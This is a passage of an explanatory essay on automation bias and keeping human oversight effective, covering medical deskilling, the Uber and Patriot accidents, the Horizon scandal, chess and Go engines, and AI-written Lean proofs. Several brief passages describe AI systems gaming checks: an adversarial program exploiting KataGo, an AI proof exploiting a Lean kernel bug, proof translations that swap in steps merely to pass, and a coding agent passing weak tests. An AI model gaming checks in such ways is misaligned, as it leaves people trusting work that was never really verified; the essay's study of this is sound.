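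People also seem to question AI less when it gives them something that looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations, of which 1,209 produced an item such as a document or a working program. In those conversations, users gave more detailed instructions, but they were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the AI's reasoning. They may have checked the work outside the conversation, for example by testing the program or showing the document to a colleague.

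### When doctors work without the AI again

Doctors who get used to an AI's help may do worse without it. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. At the end of 2021, four centers in Poland introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, doctors had the AI for some colonoscopies and not for others, depending on the date of the examination. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

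| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

Budzyń and colleagues compared the two groups without AI and found a drop of 6 percentage points. The drop was larger than chance would easily explain, and it remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggested that doctors who had come to depend on the AI were less focused without it.

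But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to gain experience with AI, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the drop. The last row of the table gives reason to suspect this. Randomized trials have generally found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI, yet these doctors detected slightly fewer with it than they had before it arrived, though that difference could be chance. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed, or the patients may have had fewer adenomas.

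Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognize an adenoma after thousands of examinations. They may have searched less actively because they were used to its prompts, or taken less care on days when they knew it was off. Researchers could test this by withdrawing the AI for several months. If the doctors had only changed their habits, their detection rate should recover quickly.

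Older evidence from mammography is consistent with this. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) examined more than 600,000 mammograms that 271 US radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the detection software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both ways, the odds of finding a cancer were about half as high with the software. Their patients and workplaces may have differed with and without the software, and it was much weaker than today's AI.

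### What accident cases can and can't show

Accident reports are far more detailed than any usage log, but they exist only because something went wrong. We therefore can't learn from them how often people rely too much on machines without any harm, or how many accidents the same machines prevented. Warnings also look clearer after an accident. Large organizations receive many warnings that come to nothing, and nobody investigates those. But the cases can show how people came to trust a particular machine, and what happened to evidence that it was failing.

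### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the car made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car recognized that a collision was imminent, but it held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms had been making its cars brake hard. Uber was relying on the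 driver during that second, but the car did not warn her until the delay was over.

Vasquez had a television show streaming on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

The car's record was far from flawless. The *New York Times* reported from company documents that Uber's cars in Arizona struggled to go 13 miles without a human taking over. Their crash record looked better, because another vehicle had hit the Uber car in most of the 37 crashes during the previous 18 months. An operator could therefore see many small failures but none that would have killed someone.

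Five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck program, emailed executives that cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that operators were seldom dismissed for poor driving. *The Information* published the email later that year. Uber's cameras filmed the operators and could have shown whether they were paying attention, but the NTSB found that managers rarely reviewed the recordings. In October 2017 Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, so there was no second operator who might have noticed Vasquez's phone.

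The NTSB blamed the crash mainly on Vasquez's failure to watch the road, but also on Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its failure to guard against automation complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

### The Patriot missile system in Iraq

The Patriot is a US Army air defense system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them automatically. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on March 23, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing its pilot. Between these incidents, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

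The Patriot had become famous in the 1991 Gulf War. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes its performance there as a consistent success and lists it among the reasons operators trusted the system. But in 1992 the US General Accounting Office found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of the Patriot's engagements, and concluded that the Army lacked the data to know whether the others had succeeded. The operators of 2003 therefore trusted the Patriot partly because of a war in which its errors had been hard to observe.

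John Hawley, an Army research psychologist who studied the Patriot for many years, wrote that operational tests before the war had revealed problems with how it classified targets, and that the Army hadn't resolved them. Army guidance from 2002 nevertheless made automatic engagement the default, because ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide. According to Kahn and colleagues, critics found that training consisted of rote drills, although operators needed practice in judgment.

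A person approved the shot that killed the Tornado's crew. The system had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that the system's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad and that the operators' training hadn't focused on recognizing false alarms.

The Army responded to the first deaths by adding a human step, but this didn't prevent another death. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how the battery that shot down the F/A-18 had kept its launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. When a false missile track appeared on the screen, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the system, which was still in automatic mode, fired.

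In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, traced the incidents to a series of human and technical failures. It also judged the Patriot a substantial success against the nine ballistic missiles that had threatened the areas it defended. With about 60 Patriot units in the field and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, there were millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly plane, so even a very low error rate could produce several deadly mistakes.

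The Patriot case alone doesn't show that the Army should have relied more on human judgment. Kahn and colleagues compare the Patriot with Aegis, a similar system that the Navy uses in a way that gives people a larger role. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which had Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian plane, but the crew reported a descending military plane. Someone who studied only that accident might conclude that the Navy should have relied more on the machine. To find out which approach is safer, we would need to know how often each one fails in comparable conditions.

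### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon is the accounting system that the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster, who ran the branch, pay the difference. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Kahn and colleagues give the number of wrongful prosecutions as 736.

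Most of Horizon's calculations were right, and the Post Office used this overall record against individuals. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, the prosecution argued that Horizon had to be robust because post offices all over the country used it. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Post Office made a more elaborate version of the argument in a civil case brought by more than 500 subpostmasters. Its expert calculated that bugs had affected few of the roughly three million monthly branch accounts, so they were very unlikely to have affected any particular one.

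This reasoning leaves out how the Post Office chose its cases. It prosecuted people because their accounts showed a shortfall, so the rate of shortfalls caused by bugs has to be compared with the rate caused by theft. If bugs caused 100 large shortfalls in every million monthly accounts and theft caused 50, Horizon would be free of such errors in 99.99% of accounts, but bugs would have caused two-thirds of the large shortfalls.

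Warnings about Horizon began early but didn't reach the people who needed them. Fujitsu, which built the system, kept a log of known errors that subpostmasters couldn't see. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having problems. *Computer Weekly* published seven subpostmasters' stories in 2009. In 2013, investigators from Second Sight reported that the Post Office had told them about two bugs affecting 76 branches. That July, a lawyer advised the Post Office that its main expert witness from Fujitsu had known of bugs and hadn't disclosed them in court. The Post Office stopped using him as a witness, but people convicted in earlier cases didn't learn of the advice until 2020.

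In the civil case, a High Court judge ruled in 2019 that the original version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust". In 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament canceled hundreds more by law.

Automation bias explains only part of the Horizon case. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of it, and the belief that the system was nearly infallible did make the accusations seem plausible. But the subpostmasters who used Horizon every day often doubted it. The Post Office had its reputation and a great deal of money at stake, and it kept defending the system while some of its staff and lawyers knew about bugs.

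### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made it harder for subpostmasters to challenge Horizon. Under a 1984 law, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended dropping this requirement. It considered the requirement burdensome, and cited the view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or come from mistakes in data entry. This view implies that software rarely makes errors that go unnoticed. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, and the change took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

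Since then, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A defendant can challenge the presumption, but the best evidence of a fault is usually in records that belong to the other side. To ask for those records, she may have to say what went wrong, which she often can't know without seeing them.

Peter Ladkin, Bev Littlewood, Harold Thimbleby and Martyn Thomas criticized the presumption in a 2020 paper, *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence*. They argued that all large programs contain errors, and that a program can work correctly almost all the time and still fail in the case before the court. Littlewood had helped show in 1993 that a long run without failures can establish little about software. He, Thomas and others later proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence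 should first disclose the system's known errors, security record and audits.

The government said in 2022 that it had no plans to review the presumption. It changed course after a television drama about the scandal caused a public outcry in January 2024. The Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence from January to April 2025 on how courts should treat evidence produced by software. The ministry raised the difficulty of requiring more proof for complex systems like Horizon without forcing prosecutors to prove the reliability of every breathalyzer. The presumption remained in force when the call for evidence closed.

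## Chess, Go and mathematics, where machines surpass experts

A chess player who doubts a computer's move can play on against the computer and find out within minutes why the move works, whereas subpostmasters had no practical way to test Horizon's figures.

Chess programs, called engines, are far stronger than any person. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies cheating at chess, lists the engine Stockfish 16 at a rating of 3544 in *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. On this scale, a player rated Δ points below an opponent can expect to score

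expected share of points = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(Δ/400))

A player rated 662 points below an opponent is expected to score 2.2%, or about two points from 100 games, with a draw counting as half a point. Comparing human and engine ratings this way is rough because engines get their ratings mostly by playing each other.

### How chess players use engines

An engine gives each possible move an evaluation, usually in hundredths of a pawn. If the best move scores +0.30 pawns and the player's move scores −0.50, her move is 0.80 pawns worse. Players use these numbers to prepare openings and to find their mistakes after a game. The rules forbid any help during most games.

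A player gains little by memorizing an engine's move without understanding it. The move may work only if she follows it with several precise moves, and her opponent may play something unexpected at any point. Professionals often prepare a move that the engine rates slightly lower, because they understand the resulting positions better or because the opponent is unlikely to have studied it. They use the engine to check whether a move is sound, but judge for themselves whether a person can play the position that follows.

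Strong players also know where engines are weaker. In a fortress, the side that is behind sets up a defense that the other side can't break. Engines have often shown a large advantage in such positions even though neither player could win. This is trust with high specificity, in Lee and See's sense, and players could develop it because they can test an evaluation by playing the position out.

### When a person plays too well

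Players and officials trust engines so much that they treat a close match between a person's moves and an engine's as possible evidence of cheating. The international chess federation, FIDE, recognizes a procedure with two stages, a screening and a full test, as Regan (2025) explained to arbiters in *Prof. Regan’s statistical system explained*. His own full test works roughly like this:

1. An engine evaluates the possible moves in each position that the player faced.
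2. A statistical model estimates how likely an honest player with the same rating would be to choose each move.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the engine's first choices, which gives the expected number of matches.
4. It compares this with the actual number and expresses the difference in standard deviations, as a z-score.

*Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* gives the basic model for the second step. If the best move has probability p₁ and move i is worse by δᵢ, then

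pᵢ = p₁ × exp(−(δᵢ ÷ s)ᶜ)

A player with a low s notices small differences between moves, and one with a high c avoids large mistakes. Suppose there are only two reasonable moves, the second is 0.2 pawns worse, and c is 0.5. A player with an s of 0.05 finds the better move 88% of the time, while a player with an s of 0.2 finds it 73% of the time.

Suppose the model gives a player a 55% chance of matching the engine in each of 250 positions. She should match it about 137.5 times, with a standard deviation of 7.9. If she matches it 169 times, her z-score is 4.0. An honest player would do this well about once in 31,574 performances, according to *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*. Regan runs millions of randomized trials with artificial players to check that the scores follow the standard bell curve.

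An honest player has a 1 in 31,574 chance of a z-score above 4, but so many people play chess that some honest players will exceed it. Suppose that one performance in 10,000 involves cheating and that every cheater scores above 4. Among a million performances, 100 cheaters and about 32 honest players would score above 4, so nearly a quarter of the people accused would be innocent. In *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, Regan requires a z-score above 5, or perhaps 4.5 or 4.75, before treating the statistics as sufficient evidence on their own. Lower scores can support other evidence or prompt arbiters to watch a player more closely.

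The test is also poor at detecting someone who cheats rarely. Help on 10 of the 250 moves would add at most ten matches with the engine's moves, or 1.3 standard deviations, although ten good moves at critical moments could win a tournament. In 2022 Carlsen, then world champion, accused Hans Niemann of cheating after losing to him in St. Louis. The organizers asked Regan to examine Niemann's play. He found it within the expected range for Niemann's rating, Time magazine reported, but he didn't think this cleared him.

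As with the unanimous witnesses, near-perfect play is suspicious only where there are independent grounds to expect mistakes, which a person's rating provides.

### What professionals learned from Go programs

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Professionals soon began to study with programs of similar strength. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each actual move with the chance after the program's own choice, simulating about 10,000 game patterns per move.

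Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often played moves that nobody had played before, and these moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs led players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new moves.

Because a program judged the moves, players could score well by memorizing the openings that programs play. But those programs beat professionals easily, so moves closer to theirs are probably better. Other causes are also possible, since the study compares one period with another. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied professional games from 2015 to 2019 and found larger improvements early in the game and among younger players. This supports the idea that players learned from the programs, but we would also expect it if much of the learning was memorization.

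The professionals played these moves without help, so the results concern learning rather than reliance. They improved, whereas the Polish doctors, after getting used to AI, found fewer adenomas when working without it. Go players study with a program to play well without it, while the doctors used theirs to get through the day's examinations and had less reason to learn from it.

### A blunder in a superhuman program

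A superhuman Go program's long record against experts didn't show how easily an opponent could exploit it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest publicly available Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo into a blunder that a human player would usually avoid, although it didn't play Go well in general.

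A player in Go captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary let KataGo build a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then gradually surrounded the ring from the outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The adversary could still win when KataGo used more computing, with ten million visits per move, where a visit is one step in its search through possible continuations.

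Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned to use the trick without a computer and beat several superhuman programs, winning 14 of 15 games against one of them.

KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by adding examples of such attacks to its training. Researchers then trained new adversaries against the improved versions. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), one adversary used a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games against a defended KataGo with 65,536 visits per move. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and defense, and a different type of neural network. These defenses stopped some known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Still, training against attacks seemed to make them harder and perhaps rarer.

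KataGo earned its reputation against opponents who were trying to play good Go, and its errors were concentrated in positions that such opponents seldom create. A professional can still learn from it, because those positions will seldom arise in her own games. But someone who gains from a machine's mistakes can look for them. A promoter of dubious tax schemes, for example, could keep rephrasing a question to a bookkeeper's AI system until it approved the deduction he wanted. The bookkeeper can learn little from her own 300 ordinary questions about how the system would respond to him.

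### Trusting the check instead of the author

Mathematicians can accept a proof from an AI system without trusting the system, because a separate program can check the proof. They began using such programs before AI could write long proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that equal spheres can't be packed more densely than in the familiar pyramid of oranges. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right but couldn't certify all of it.

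Hales led a project to write his proof of the Kepler conjecture as a formal proof, which a computer can check down to the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the project took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Lean, the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, contains a small program called the kernel that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. An AI may fail a thousand times before it finds a proof, but the kernel rejects the failed attempts. In the formula for the value of a check, q is close to 1 and f is close to zero. The AI's error rate then affects how long the work takes, but hardly affects whether people should believe a proof that passes.

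Running the check can still take effort. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Anthropic asked him to look at its 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem, and that his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't vouch for the proof until he saw the code run, so it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

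A checker must also confirm that the proof has no gaps or added assumptions. Lean lets users write "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing part of a proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports a proof that uses no placeholders and only Lean's three standard axioms.

The kernel itself can contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour, as *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes.

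The independent checker nanoda didn't have the same bug, so running both would have helped. But according to Lean's release notes (2026), a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, as Kumar demonstrated. A second checker protects well against accidental errors, but less well against an AI that has learned to search for anything a checker will accept.

### Whether the theorem is the one people meant

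The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: no natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. But in Lean, zero is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a proof that has no bearing on Fermat's problem.

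A formal proof may also cover less than readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its AI, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in around 38 of those, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper addresses an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who trusted one of these main results just because the paper came with Lean code would have trusted it for the wrong reason.

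Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption in computer science, as Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity* (2026) reported that week. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle about setting switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. The task is to determine whether some setting of all the switches satisfies every rule.

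With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, and under the hypothesis, the time needed had to grow exponentially with n. The new algorithm runs in roughly exp(n ÷ √log n) time, according to Aaronson (2026), so the exponent grows more slowly than n. The proof came with a Lean check.

Experts still had to compare the Lean statement with the announcement. Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker time bound that still refutes the hypothesis. He also calculated that the algorithm is no better than trying every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches or rules, far more than any computer could store. The theorem therefore matters for theory, but the algorithm is no help with practical problems such as a company's scheduling.

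The proof was also hard for people to learn from. Ryan Williams of MIT led the outside review and recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. They worked without pay or confidentiality agreements (Xu Yue, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*). Impagliazzo called OpenAI's first version impossible to read, so the team prepared a clearer one before the release and planned a fully readable proof.

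A committee of five outside experts did a similar task for OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. This theory describes the carriers of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The committee focused on whether the definitions and statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

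*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee that found this problem wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited earlier work on which the construction depends. The proof checker's kernel couldn't have detected either problem.

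A written proof may be wrong even when the formal theorem is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written and Lean versions of an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow and found that the Lean version doesn't follow the written argument. An AI that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean's proof checker accepts the result, so it may replace a faulty step with a different one that works. Someone who studies the written version could then learn a wrong argument for a true theorem.

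Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, even with an imaginary machine that could solve many other unsolvable problems. The result concerns all possible texts, so we can't infer from it how often a good translator errs on ordinary ones.

### Errors in a proof that experts had accepted

Formal checking can reveal mistakes in human work that many experts have relied on. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. In 2026, staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean code in 24 days.

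Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the formalization exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, wrong table entries and missing conditions. But 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy, and the most serious concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says that the theorem is true but the published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

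Experts were right to believe the theorem even though part of the published proof was faulty. Their confidence probably rested partly on the many related results that were consistent with it. The case also suggests how errors can go unnoticed in work by careful people with no commercial reason to hide them.

To confirm that the formal version states the right theorem, someone would still have to read about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, including those of 26 exceptional groups. That is about one line for every 7,700 in the proof, but Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of those groups carefully. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. If a definition had accidentally described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false and impossible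 to prove.

### Why most advice is harder to check

Chess and Go players learn the result of a game within hours and can replay a position as often as they like. Mathematicians may wait years for a proof, but they can then check it without knowing how reliable its author is. But a tax office may audit a return that a bookkeeper prepares years later or not at all, and the bookkeeper can't file two versions to see which one passes.

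She also can't give her question to a proof checker, because tax law is written in ordinary language whose meaning people dispute. Programmers are somewhere in between. Their automatic tests give fast and clear results, but a test suite, like a formal theorem, can be too weak. Dissanayake and colleagues' coding agent, for example, passed its tests with code that ignored refunds.

Another obstacle is that confirming that no solution exists can be harder than checking a proposed one. In the puzzle behind the Exponential Time Hypothesis, anyone can confirm that a proposed setting of the switches works by going through the rules once. When no setting works, nobody knows a comparably short way to confirm that in every case. Similarly, the bookkeeper may need only a few minutes to look up a rule that allows a deduction, but may have to search the whole tax code to confirm that no other rule forbids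 it.

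## Measures that keep human oversight working when errors are rare

A firm that can't run its AI's answers through a proof checker has to rely on people, who are poor at finding rare mistakes. It can plant mistakes for them to find, have them do some of the work by hand, change when and how they see the AI's advice, pay them differently, or tell them later how their decisions turned out. Most tests of these measures used an advisor that erred often, or no AI at all.

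### False threats in airport luggage

An airport screener may work for years without seeing a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which is the best-studied form of seeded error:

1. The system adds a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the images of some passengers' bags, usually between 1% and 4% of them.
2. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button.
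3. The system immediately tells her whether the threat was a planted one. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag.
4. The system records what she missed. European Union (EU) rules require extra training for screeners who miss too many planted threats.

Laboratory experiments show that planted targets can help people find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for letters hidden among similar shapes. In one experiment, 32 students found 68.0% of the real targets without planted ones and 75.6% with them. False alarms didn't clearly increase. Eye tracking showed that the students examined about as many shapes in both conditions, but with planted targets they looked sooner at shapes resembling the most frequently planted letter.

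The benefit didn't extend to targets that were never planted. In an experiment with 160 students and two possible target letters, some students saw only one of the letters planted. They became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. A firm that plants wrong tax rates might therefore make its bookkeeper better at spotting wrong rates but no better at noticing a missing exemption.

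Becker and colleagues also found that planted targets seemed to work by making targets appear more common, and that feedback wasn't essential. In the eye-tracking experiment, 20% of the ordinary displays contained a target, and the planted ones raised the overall share to 40%. An airport that plants threats in 3% of bags changes a screener's expectations much less, and it's unclear from this experiment whether planting so few is enough.

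Schwark and colleagues also tried falsely telling some people that they had missed targets, according to the meta-analysis *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. This can make people more willing to report a target and help them find more rare ones. In an office, people who report errors more readily would probably also override more right answers, which is harmful when nearly all answers are right.

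### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Screeners' scores on planted threats predict how well they find real prohibited items. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

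But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted images. An airport that relied on the planted-image scores would overestimate its security. The 79% also depends on how well the testers hid the items, since the odds of finding an item in the hardest tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest.

Some planted threats look artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 professional screeners 600 such images, with and without the threat. About one image in six had this flaw, which made the threat easier to find. The researchers estimated that without it, the airport's miss rate would be 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Where the system put the threats mattered more. When the researchers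 left out images of nearly empty bags and trays, where a terrorist would be unlikely to hide anything, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower.

Planted errors could give people false confidence. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it planted nothing there. They therefore recommend continuing covert tests with real objects.

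A small firm would also struggle to measure one person's vigilance this way. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 planted images per screener to tell better screeners from worse ones with moderate reliability, and several hundred to do it reliably enough for decisions about someone's job. If the bookkeeper's firm planted errors in 3% of her 300 questions a year, she would need about 11 years to see 100 of them. The firm could learn more by pooling results from many employees.

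Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones escape notice:

estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

If reviewers find 6 real errors in 1,000 answers and catch 60% of planted errors, the estimated total is 10 real errors, of which they missed 4. If real errors are harder to find than planted ones, as at the airport, the true total is higher.

### Paying people to find planted errors

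Earlier theorems by Yin, Su and Li showed that paying for accuracy becomes ever more expensive as an AI approaches perfection. Their remedy is a bonus for correcting seeded errors. Let ρ be the share of tasks that contain a planted error, b the bonus for correcting one, μ(b) its value to the worker, e her effort, q(e) the chance that this effort catches an error, and c(e) what the effort costs her. She then chooses the effort at which

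ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

The left side is her gain from a little more effort, and the right side is the added burden on her. Neither side includes the AI's error rate, so she keeps working just as hard when the AI improves.

Suppose again that a check costs the bookkeeper $1 and catches half of all errors. If the firm plants errors in 5% of answers and pays her $40 for each planted error she corrects, she earns $1 per check on average, just enough to cover its cost. The firm then pays an average of $1 per answer. If it instead paid a bonus for every correct answer, it would pay about $200 per answer when the AI errs once in 100.

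Although the scheme makes checking affordable, checking can still cost the firm more than it saves. If an error costs the firm $1,000 and the AI errs once in 1,000 answers, the firm pays $1 for every 50 cents it saves.

Planting errors has costs of its own. Someone has to prepare them, know the right answers, and remove any that the reviewer misses before anyone acts on them. In data labeling, a task with a planted error also yields no usable label. For a simple version of this problem, Yin and colleagues derive the best seeding rate from the bonus b and the fixed payment per task w₀:

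ρ = (√(w₀(w₀ + b²)) − w₀) ÷ b²

With w₀ = 1, the best rate of planted errors is about 9% for a bonus of 10 and 5% for a bonus of 20, so a larger bonus lets the employer plant fewer errors.

In simulations, the scheme cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% with survey data and about 70% with protein data. The simulated workers behaved exactly as the theory assumes, so we don't yet know how real ones would respond.

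Real workers might learn to recognize the planted errors and ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's own past mistakes that someone has corrected. These look natural, but an accurate AI makes few of them, and they include only the kinds of mistake that somebody has already caught. An employer can instead alter correct answers to create as many errors as needed, but some may be obvious. Yin and colleagues think obvious corrections matter less when most of the effort goes into finding the mistake, as in proofreading, because the reviewer still has to read the whole text.

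### Doing some of the work by hand

Briefly returning a task to a person can restore some of their attention. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested this with the flight simulator from the gauge experiments. At first, all groups were poor at noticing the automation's failures. In the middle of the second of three sessions, some participants controlled the gauges manually for ten minutes. Afterward, they noticed significantly more failures than participants whose gauges had stayed automated throughout.

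Practice also has to cover the right skill. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and fly by hand was largely intact, even though they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed. By analogy, the bookkeeper would need to practice working out which tax rule applies, since filling in the form by hand would teach her little.

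Manual work takes time and, when the advisor is superhuman, reduces accuracy. If the AI errs on 1% of questions and the bookkeeper on 10%, doing a tenth of the work herself would raise the overall error rate from 1% to 1.9%. She can avoid most of this loss by answering those questions first and then comparing her answers with the AI's. The comparison also gives her an independent check on the AI, which she wouldn't get if she read its answers first.

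### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designs make people think before they can accept a recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of them with 199 people, who had to choose lower-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in pictured meals. One asked people for their own decision before showing the AI's recommendation, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only if they asked. Together, these "cognitive forcing functions" reduced overreliance significantly more than simply showing people the AI's recommendation with an explanation.

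People disliked the designs that worked best, which is a problem for companies that sell the software. Those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most from the designs, but they are probably not the reviewers employers worry about most.

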